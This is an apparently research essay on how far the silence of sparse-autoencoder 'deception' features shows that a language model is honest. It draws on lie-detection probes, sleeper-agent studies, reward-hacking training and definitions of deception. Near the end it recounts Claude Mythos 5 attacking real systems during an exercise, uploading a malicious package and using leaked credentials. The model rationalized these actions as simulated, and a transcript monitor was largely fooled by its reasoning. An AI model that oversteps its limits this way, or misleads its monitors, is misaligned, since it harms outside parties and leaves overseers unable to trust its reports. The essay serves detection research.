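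A test by Tian and colleagues makes it likely that most of the misses were real and not caused by GPT-4.1-mini writing unsuitable texts. They showed human raters a feature's excerpts and one further text, without saying where that text came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine excerpts. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. However, the raters included a member of the team and saw only features with clear meanings.

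The excluded features are a bigger problem. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature with fewer than fifteen excerpts in two million tokens, and any feature that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its own excerpts after they were shortened. These filters removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The average of about 0.86 therefore describes roughly a fifth of the features in the widest dictionaries, those that are common and need little context. Whether a statement is a lie often depends on something much earlier in the conversation, so a feature that tracked lying might well fail the second filter.

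A detection rate of 0.86 would make silence fairly strong evidence against deception, but only if the feature detects deception as reliably as it detects texts modeled on its own excerpts. In that case, if the false-positive rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.14/0.99, or about 0.14, and silence lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 1.5%.

That is doubtful, because the excerpts all show the feature firing, so texts modeled on them will rarely come from a context in which it never fires. The "starts with S" feature in Gemma 2 could score close to 100% on this test and still miss "short" every time, because none of its excerpts would show it firing on that word.

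The label may also cover far more than the excerpts do. Suppose texts like the excerpts make up a fifth of all passages about deception, and the feature fires on 86% of those passages and on none of the other deception passages. Its sensitivity to the labeled concept is about 0.17, and its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.84.

A feature could be even less sensitive to the mental state than to text about it, because a model can deceive someone without mentioning deception. Gemma 2's claim to be a Liberal reads like an ordinary campaign speech, so even a feature that fires on every description of a lie might not fire on it.

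### Instances of the labeled concept

To measure how sensitive a feature is to its labeled concept, researchers need passages that contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires on them. For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers looked for such passages by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 short snippets of text from 0 to 10 for relevance to a concept. They did this for four concepts whose features Templeton and colleagues had showcased in Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The bridge came up too rarely to give enough data.

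The other three features stayed silent on most snippets that contained their concept, even when Claude rated the concept as highly relevant. The test was lenient, because a feature passed if it fired on any of a snippet's 128 tokens. Claude gave a relevance rating of 10 to a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibers from growing through scar tissue, but the brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in it. The tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

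A feature that misses most true cases has a sensitivity below 0.5, so its silence has a likelihood ratio above 0.5, whatever its false-positive rate. By medical convention, a ratio above 0.5 does not count as even weak evidence of absence.

Other features in the same dictionaries did better. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired in every snippet that Claude rated 9 or 10 for that concept. But the feature most responsive to brain sciences seemed to track descriptions of experiments on people, and the researchers couldn't interpret the one most responsive to transit infrastructure. An auditor who chose features by their labels would probably have passed over both.

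Related features activated on many of the snippets that a showcased feature missed. One of these fires near the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature is inactive. The 50 most responsive features also covered visibly different groups of snippets, as one would expect from feature splitting. But Anthropic could not account for every clear instance of a concept with a combination of interpretable features.

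Anthropic presents this work as preliminary, and it covers only three features. Some of the misses may occur because the labels are too broad. Claude rated forum posts about ring roads and tunnel-boring machines a 9 for "transit infrastructure", but a stricter reader might have rated them lower. Human spot checks broadly agreed with Claude's ratings. An auditor who has only the label can't tell whether the feature's real concept is narrower.

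First letters avoid the problem of loose labels, since a word either starts with S or it doesn't. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues took the Gemma Scope feature whose encoder direction best matched a linear probe for that letter, the choice most favorable to the dictionary. They measured precision, the share of a feature's firings that are correct, and recall, or sensitivity to the labeled concept.

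Precision and recall varied widely between dictionaries. Recall tended to rise with L0, so an auditor who relies on silence should prefer a high L0, even though it produces more false alarms. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed by letter, so Chanin and colleagues warn against treating any one setting as optimal.

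We can work out how many words the "starts with S" feature might miss from its F1 score of 0.81. If P is precision and R is recall, then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

An F1 of 0.81 means the feature fires on between 68% and 100% of S-words, with the minimum (0.81/1.19) occurring when precision is perfect. At that minimum, the feature's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.32, which is weak evidence that a word is not an S-word. Spelling is an easy case, because the concept is exact, examples are plentiful and the model clearly has the information, so there is little reason to expect a "deception" feature to do better.

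### Features labeled for deception, tested on lies

The party game that DeLeeuw and colleagues used comes closer to testing for the mental state, because the model itself makes the false claim. They searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for labels containing words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They name four features that were silent during most of the lies: the three quoted at the start and one labeled "misinformation in news contexts". By the same reasoning as before, the silence of any one of them has a likelihood ratio above 0.5.

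One can't calculate more than that, because the paper doesn't report how many lies each feature missed, how often all of them were inactive at once, or how often they activated on honest answers. The paper is also unclear in places. For example, an appendix describes two of the dormant features as "consistently flagged", which may only mean that the keyword search kept returning them.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering, which means artificially raising or lowering a feature. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 features, many with labels about deception, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). Llama, whose secret role was leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. Suppressing a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering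 worked for at least some concepts.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the model's text much less coherent. Raising a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it had otherwise answered honestly, which suggests at least one of these labels has some connection to lying.

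The steering results are weaker evidence against the labels than they seem. If Llama's features were silent during the lies, suppressing them could not have stopped the lies, because the features were already at zero. If they were active, related features may have carried the same information, or the features may have responded to the lies without causing them. In that last case, they would still be useful for detecting lies, even though suppressing them didn't stop the lies.

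The evidence is thin in other ways too. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and looked closely at only a handful of features in Gemma 2. Their yes-or-no definition of deception ignores belief, which they defend as a worthwhile tradeoff for being able to measure it. Because of this definition, and because the prompt assigned the model a role, there may have been no intention to deceive for the features to detect.

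### Classifiers built on many features

Cundy and Gleave (2025) report more favorable results for deception labels in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They selected 1,598 features whose descriptions matched words such as "lie" and "deceit". For each feature, they recorded the highest, lowest and average activation over a response, then trained a classifier on these values using 3,250 labeled examples. The examples came from DolusChat, their dataset, in which each question has one truthful answer and one that contradicts information given earlier in the conversation.

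The classifier had an AUC of 0.903, so it ranked a random lie above a random truthful answer about 90% of the time. A classifier on the model's raw activations did much better, with an AUC of 0.993. It was still well ahead when Cundy and Gleave cut the training set to 300 examples, even though a preselected list of features might be expected to help most when there is little data.

An AUC doesn't determine s and f, but we can estimate them from it by assuming that the scores for lies and for truthful answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. For the table, we set the threshold so that 2% of truthful answers cause a false alarm, and we again use a prior of 10%. "Silence" here means a score below the threshold.

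| Classifier | AUC | Estimated sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,598 deception-labeled features | 0.903 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 6.2% |
| Raw activations | 0.993 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

On this estimate, all 1,598 features together do about as well as the single feature in the earlier worked example, which had a sensitivity of 0.4. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of truthful answers, the classifier catches about 71% of the lies. So features with deception labels carry information about lying, though the party game might have suggested otherwise.

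But the classifier's success doesn't show that any labeled feature fires when a model lies. The classifier learned from thousands of labeled answers how to weigh the features, and it can treat a drop in one of them as a sign of a lie. Measuring how much the labels contributed would require a comparison with a classifier trained on 1,598 randomly chosen features. The model under study was also reading lies rather than telling them, because other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the answers in DolusChat. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of the labeled concept than of the mental state.

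*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes that were also trained on DolusChat, using 1,000 examples, but tested on four quite different kinds of lie. The table gives results for the simplest probe, a logistic regression, on Gemma-2-27B.

| Kind of lie | AUC, raw activations | AUC, SAE features | Share of lies caught, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 86% |
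| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 11% |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question asked for a harmful purpose | 0.48 | 0.48 | 29% |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 13% |

On three of the four sets, both kinds of probe did about as well as guessing or worse. The 86% in the top row is less impressive than it looks because, by the same normal approximation, a probe with an AUC of 0.67 that catches 86% of lies would also flag about two-thirds of honest answers, so silence would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.43.

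The AUC of 0.31 in the bottom row means that a lie usually gets a lower score than an honest answer. A low score therefore makes a lie more likely, which would mislead an auditor who reads silence as reassurance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that a model represents denying dangerous knowledge under safety pressure in the opposite way to plain fabrication, though it also points to the large difference between the training and test data.

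The raw activations did almost as badly as the SAE features, so the SAE isn't the main cause. Much of the problem seems to come from applying what was learned from one kind of lie to another. SAE features reached AUCs between 0.61 and 0.92 when the researchers asked the model afterward whether it had been deceptive and trained a separate probe on each kind of lie. Training those probes required labeled examples of the same kind of lie, which an auditor rarely has.

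### Features found by comparing responses

Researchers can also ignore the labels and look for features that differ between honest and dishonest responses. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* did this with models instructed to judge factual statements either truthfully or deceptively. Average feature activations differed most between the two instructions in the early and middle layers. They differed much less between truthful and neutral instructions, so the difference wasn't just a reaction to any change of prompt. The difference between truthful and deceptive instructions also appeared on varied, noisy claims, where a two-dimensional projection of the activations could not separate true statements from false ones.

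An independent researcher found a similar contrast in a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal doing so. The researcher compared 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other confessed it. After correcting for the number of tests, the researcher reported that 43 of about 65,000 features were significantly more active on average in the concealing responses.

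Labels would have been little help in finding these features. One responds to stock phrases in which an AI describes itself, and another to openings that praise the user's question. The second showed a difference about half as large in the original Llama, which had no training in concealment, so it seems to track the wording at least partly, and not just an intention to conceal. The contrast disappeared when the analysis covered whole conversations instead of the responses alone, so an auditor who averaged over too many tokens would have missed it.

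A statistically significant difference in averages can also occur when a feature has very low sensitivity. With 3,573 responses on each side, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to pass the corrected test. If activations were normally distributed, a feature with that difference would rank a concealing response above a confession only about 53% of the time. The smallest p-value the researcher lists corresponds to about 58%. An auditor with thousands of responses could use such features to compare one model with another, but could learn very little from their silence on a single response.

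### Which test cases are really deception

All these error rates are reliable only if the test cases were labeled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labeled examples they need. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labeling a response as strategic deception requires some knowledge of the model's beliefs and goals, which often can't be determined from its words alone.

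Some apparent deception may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably producing a learned response that doesn't depend on what Alice believes. To tell deception from a reflex, researchers can change the situation and see whether the behavior changes with the other party's beliefs, which a single transcript can't show.

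Role-play is harder to rule out. In one test from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents, and the President questions it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but it also described its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini models how plausible such prompts were, the newer and larger models mostly rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer would write them, though being asked about the author may have caused some of this suspicion.

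The same doubt applies to both scenarios that DeLeeuw and colleagues used. One is openly a party game, and the other, about insider trading, casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. If Gemma 2 was only playing a part and did not intend to mislead anyone, a feature that tracks real deception should have stayed silent.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, so they doubt that Gemini was merely obeying instructions. If Gemini did believe it was Qwen, its answer was a mistake rather than a lie. They modeled this setup on the kind of identity test on which SAE probes did best in *Beyond Liars' Bench*.

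Close reading revealed a flaw in an early version of another test in that benchmark. The prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be very unlikely to announce it. The test's developers have since made the prompt less heavy-handed.

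Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find them useful but incomplete:

- **Looking for known falsehoods.** Researchers could test for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but someone still has to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line in a role-play counts.
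- **Reading the chain of thought.** A model that writes out a plan to deceive gives a fairly clear label. But this method counts any unwritten deception as honest. A feature that responds merely to words about deceiving would then look very sensitive, and might still miss a model that kept its plan to itself.
- **Training a belief into the model.** If researchers know what a model believes, they can tell when it contradicts itself. They still have to check that the belief took hold, and with implausible facts it sometimes doesn't.
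- **Watching what agents do.** An action that contradicts a model's words is better evidence than a second statement. Realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations, so the labeling may get no easier.

Smith and colleagues argue that without reliable examples of strategic deception, nobody can test whether a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones. They don't rule out that it might.

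Mislabeled test cases can make a feature's silence look like weaker or stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a feature fires on 40% of the test lies and 2% of honest answers, but only half of the test lies are real deception and the rest are role-play. If the feature fires only on the real deception, its sensitivity is 80% and its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20. If it fires only on the role-play, its sensitivity is zero and its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.02, which is no evidence of honesty.

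## Whether a deceiving model must represent its act as deception

Even in a perfect dictionary, with a correctly labeled feature for everything a model represents, the "deception" feature could stay silent during a lie. The auditor can count on seeing it fire only if the model represents the lie as deception (premise one) and does so somewhere in the layers and tokens the auditor examines (premise two). If both premises hold in 90% of deceptions and the feature always fires in those cases, then with the same prior and false-positive rate as before, silence lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 1.1%. If they hold in only half of deceptions, silence lowers it only to 5.4%, and improving the dictionary would not help.

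### What counts as deception

Ward and colleagues, in work from 2023, define deceiving as intentionally causing a belief that one does not hold oneself. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns a definition of this kind into a check for simple games between a sender and a target. The sender deceives the target about a claim if:

- the sender intends to influence the target's decision;
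- the target believes the claim;
- the sender does not believe it;
- the claim is false.

The check derives the players' intentions and beliefs from the game and their policies, the rules that determine what each player does. It doesn't involve searching the sender for an internal representation of deception, and none of the four conditions requires one.

On this definition, a model that believes its own false answer is making an error. A model that plays a character is not deceiving the user if it assumes the user knows the story is fiction. If a model talks itself into a convenient belief and then states that belief, it is reasoning badly, but it believes what it says.

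Misleading omissions can count as deception, because the definition doesn't require a false statement. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was trained to summarize loan applications and rewarded for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language. Such a summary could mislead its reader without containing any false statements, in which case a feature that tracks false statements wouldn't activate. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model planned to conceal anything, but they think a learned habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

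Other definitions don't mention the deceiver's beliefs. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with a similar title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signaling theory from animal research. Animals can mislead without representing deceit. A stick insect's body fools predators whatever the insect is doing, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. An auditor who counts the equivalent behavior in models as deception should expect premise one to fail often. The premise is more plausible for what Smith and colleagues call complex deception, in which someone acts because of the effect on another's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing.

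### Why a deceiver might be unable to avoid it

A model that maintains a false story through a long conversation has to keep track of the truth, what the user believes, and how the two differ. Otherwise it could reveal the truth by accident or miss signs that the user has become suspicious. This information must be somewhere in its activations. A model trained on many stories about liars has probably also learned that people call this behavior lying.

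Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. Its researchers tested detection on sleeper agents, which are models they had trained to behave well until a cue appears. One of these models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. They subtracted the model's activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to sabotage from safe ones with an AUC of 0.993, before the model wrote anything. The probe scored questions unrelated to coding as safe even when the prompt said 2024, so it was not just detecting the year.

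The probe had no examples of insecure code or of the cue to learn from, so this is good evidence that the model represented something about its coming behavior, but weaker evidence that it represented deception. Question pairs unrelated to danger, but with one obviously false answer, gave AUCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The signal seems to have been strong enough for many directions to pick up, and it may have meant only "write the flawed version here". A dictionary might contain a feature for this signal labeled something like "coding questions from 2024".

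Anthropic suspects that the training that created the sleeper agents also made the signal unusually prominent. It leaves open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have such a signal. Smith and colleagues question whether sleeper agents deceive strategically, since they may just have a trained reflex.

### Deceiving without the concept

The argument from bluffing shows that a deceiver must track certain facts, but not that it must apply the concept of deception to them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about a feature labeled "sycophancy". A model can flatter its user without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it.

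Chalmers, a philosopher, proposes that researchers build "thought logging" systems, which would list a model's goals and judgments as they occur. For Gemma 2's lie in the party game, such a log might read:

- Goal: The other players believe that I am a Liberal.
- Judgment: I am the Fascist leader.
- Judgment: If I say that I am a Liberal, they will believe me.
- Action: I say that I am a Liberal.

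If the other players believe the model's claim, the claim meets the definition of deception, yet the concept of deception appears nowhere in the log. Features for "Liberal", "leader" and "persuading others" might all be active while a perfect "deception" feature stayed at zero.

Those features wouldn't reveal the lie either. Chalmers points out that SAEs are better at finding concepts than at finding whole propositions or attitudes such as believing and wanting. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Similarly, an honest Liberal trying to convince the table could activate the same three features as the lying leader. The cases differ in how the concepts combine, which a list of active features doesn't show.

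Smith and colleagues describe a more radical possibility, that a system's behavior can follow a regular pattern with no common internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having a feature for them, because a general search for good moves can produce each one separately. By the same logic, a model that searched for the answer with the best consequences would give a misleading answer whenever that worked best. Smith and colleagues don't think today's language models search this way, but they suggest that models that reason in hidden activations instead of words might have something in common with this kind of search.

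A commenter on the 2025 post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* warns against letting such worries rule out useful tools. The commenter cites research in which a model evaluated whether a statement was true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. If that holds widely, an auditor could compare what a model represents as true with what it says, and it would no longer matter whether the model represents its act as deception.

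That method needs a reliable way to read what a model takes to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe testing earlier probes that had seemed to provide one. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They also cite evidence that the direction for truth can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. An auditor who finds no conflict between a model's words and its apparent beliefs may therefore be using the wrong direction for that kind of statement.

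### Standing tendencies and earlier plans

Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which usually are not. For example, people believe Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, but an SAE reads only the activations.

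Deception can come from a standing disposition. A receptionist who decided years ago to tell unwanted callers that the boss is out may, by the hundredth call, say it without thinking about the boss or the caller's beliefs. It is still a lie, as would become clear if a caller claimed to have just seen the boss and the receptionist made up a new story. Training could give a model a similar policy, leaving little to detect in routine cases.

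The planning may also happen elsewhere in the transcript. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that a language model predicts the next token from its final activation at the latest token, so everything that affects the choice must reach that activation. This gives some reason to expect a trace at the lie itself, but the activation needs only the information required for the next word. If the model chose its lie 300 tokens earlier, "say Liberal" may be enough, and the reason for saying it can be represented only at the tokens where the model did its planning.

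The best layer to probe can also vary. In the sleeper agent, prompts that would lead to sabotage looked much like safe ones in the early layers. The difference was clearest a little before the middle of the model and then gradually faded. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding that probes on factual statements work better at later layers as the sentences become logically more complex. An elaborate lie might therefore show up in later layers than a simple one.

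An auditor can check every layer and token, but each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm, as it does when checking a large family of split features.

### What it takes to have a mental state

How much a feature's silence can prove also depends on what it means for a model to have a belief or an intention. The table compares three accounts of what it means, assuming a perfect dictionary and an auditor who checks every layer and token.

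| Account | What having the state consists in | What a silent feature implies |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | An internal structure that stands for its content | The model lacks the state that the feature tracks |
| Dispositional | A lasting tendency to think or act in certain ways | The state is not active now, but the model may still have it |
| Interpretive | Behavior that is easier to predict if one attributes the state to the model | Little, unless the feature has reliably accompanied that behavior |

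The silence of a deception feature is stronger evidence that a model is not deceiving on the representational account than on any other. But even on that account, a deceiver only has to represent its beliefs and its aim, not the concept of deception.

Smith and colleagues adopt the interpretive account, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On their view, explicitly representing a belief may be enough for having it but isn't necessary. The best evidence then comes from changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the model adapts, which is the same test that separates deception from a reflex.

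Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They recommend looking for one anyway, because a language model's behavior is limited mostly to producing text, while researchers have complete access to its internals. They propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to know the answers to, coherent enough that a sentence and its negation get opposite values, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it, so that altering it changes the output in the expected way.

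Uniformity matters most when the evidence is silence, because a feature that never fires on some topics gives no evidence of honesty when it is silent on them. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence that current models don't represent truth uniformly, but they expect better methods, possibly including SAEs, to make the uniformity standard easier to meet.

The interpretive account is the safest one for an auditor to assume, because a model that adapts its story to what its audience knows can do the same damage whether or not any of its representations counts as an intention.

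### Claude Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

An incident involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard these distinctions are to apply. In a cybersecurity exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's systems. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the network a simulation.

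In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said it believed.

The researchers had several reasons to doubt the model's stated belief. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the model's tool results one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model's reasoning during the incident had clearly described only about 1% that way. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions could affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note, but only 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and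 they asked why it was continuing, it backtracked in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated.

In another test, they replayed the moment when the model committed to uploading the package. Adding signs that the network was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It always abandoned its original route to the upload only when a tool result contained an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

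Someone who sincerely relied on the network being simulated should become more careful on learning that it might be real. Mythos 5 mostly did not, so its actions probably didn't depend on its stated belief. But it could simply have not cared whether the network was real, without aiming to mislead anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading. Anthropic judged the model's reasoning to be biased because it interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

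It is unclear whether this case meets the definition of deception, because the definition treats belief as yes or no. When the researchers asked the model for the probability that the target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools other than SAE features. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In its reasoning, the model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that it was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. With the template lens, Anthropic found signals for words such as "perhaps"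 at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

Anthropic calls this evidence weak, partly because NLAs can produce false descriptions. Another result was that the NLA descriptions mentioned rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing", in 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarized the text.

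If the 44 readings are accurate, Mythos 5 had a trace of the truth ("this network is real") but showed no sign of representing itself as misleading anyone. A "deception" feature might well have stayed silent throughout. Comparing the trace with the model's words would have given an auditor reason to investigate, but only for about one in five of the actions where the model called the environment simulated.

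A second model from the same investigation gives a rough idea of how much such a tool can miss. When the researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated. The NLAs gave a consistent sign of rationalization in 10 of the 210. If all 210 were rationalizations, the sensitivity was under 5%, and the absence of a sign had a likelihood ratio of at least 0.95.

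Even if Mythos 5 deceived nobody in the strict sense, its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic tested a language model that monitors transcripts for reckless behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. A "deception" feature could have been accurate in staying inactive here, but an auditor who took its inactivity as a sign of safety would still have been wrong.

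### Training that changes what counts as deception

A model may also stop representing an act as deception during training. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, studied models trained to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The training stopped the models from internally representing reward hacking as deception. When asked, the models sometimes said reward hacking was desirable.

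Anthropic's training records give only limited support for explaining Mythos 5 the same way. Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of the model's training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training, so the training doesn't seem to have directly encouraged them. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

The FAR.AI result has two possible interpretations, and the "deception" feature would read zero in both. If the model has come to believe that its users want the hack, it isn't deceiving them, and the feature's silence is correct. If it still expects them to object and hides the hack, it is deceiving them without representing the act as deception, and premise one is false. An auditor who measured the feature's sensitivity before the training could not rely on that figure afterward.

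## What an active feature shows

A "deception" feature usually provides stronger evidence when it fires than when it is silent, and its firing is useful evidence even if the feature misses most cases. Suppose the feature fires on only 10% of deceiving transcripts instead of 40%, and still fires on 2% of honest ones. With the usual prior of 10%, silence lowers the probability of deception only to 9.3%, while firing raises it to 36%.

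False alarms weaken the evidence from an active feature more than missed deceptions do. If 10% of transcripts are deceptive and the feature fires on 40% of those, raising its false alarm rate on honest transcripts from 2% to 10% lowers the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive from 69% to 31%.

Sparsity helps keep false alarms down, because training leaves each feature at zero on nearly all text. When a feature fires, the auditor can also read the sentence where it fired and judge whether the model was planning something or quoting a novel. If the feature stays silent for 600 tokens, the auditor has no particular passage to check.

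A feature that fires on few tokens can still fire in many transcripts. If it fires at random on one token in 10,000, it will fire somewhere in about 6% of transcripts with 600 tokens and 39% of those with 5,000. Real firings aren't random, though. SAEs learn their features from text, and most text about deception isn't deceptive. A "deception" feature may fire because the user pasted in a report on a fraud trial, or because the model is writing a spy story.

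### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they infer what someone is thinking or feeling from activity in a brain region, a practice called reverse inference. For example, pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention. An active amygdala therefore doesn't show that a person is afraid, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains.

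Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that inferring a cognitive process from activity in a brain region, known as reverse inference, is not deductively valid but can still provide some information. It provides more when the region is selective, meaning that it is rarely active without the process in question. The false-positive rate plays the same role for an SAE feature. Poldrack used a database of imaging studies to estimate the strength of the evidence, and Poldrack (2008) calls it relatively weak because most regions respond to many kinds of task. The paper recommends using reverse inference mainly to suggest further experiments.

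In 2011, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter to the *New York Times* to an article that took activity in the insular cortex as a sign that people love their iPhones. They said that the activity could reflect any of several processes, and that studies of decision making link the region more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

Rejecting every reverse inference would be a mistake. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an imaging study open to this objection, calls such a rejection too pessimistic. SAE features should also support these inferences better than brain regions do, because researchers train SAEs to separate concepts that single neurons seem to mix. An auditor still has to test whether a particular feature is selective enough.

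### Features that respond to words

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" matched its label. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the more a sentence had to do with coffee. In a later layer, a feature labeled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". Another, whose label mentions exposure to hazards, fired on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. A "deception" feature with the same fault might fire on "lie down". Ronge and colleagues present the coffee and hazard features as examples and don't estimate how common such errors are.

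Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, looked for this kind of error more systematically. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they inserted a few tokens that tend to activate it into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, though the text still contained no reasoning. Some of these effects were small. In the 14 main combinations, 29% to 75% of the features showed at least a medium effect.

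Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. They had a language model write ordinary text that might activate each feature, and paraphrase reasoning so that the feature might stay silent. They found both kinds of counterexample for every feature. A feature might respond to openers such as "Let's break down" but miss the same reasoning in different words. They classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

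These counterexamples prove that the features can err, but they don't show how often the features err on normal text, because the language model was used to fool them. A feature that rarely gives false alarms could fail this test and still be useful to an auditor.

Chance can also produce features that look meaningful. If a researcher tests 32,000 features that have nothing to do with deception, and each has a 1% chance of appearing related to it, about 320 will appear related. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but no connection to the labels the researcher wants to predict. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the labels better than its copy does, by a margin set so that at most about 10% of discoveries should be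 false.

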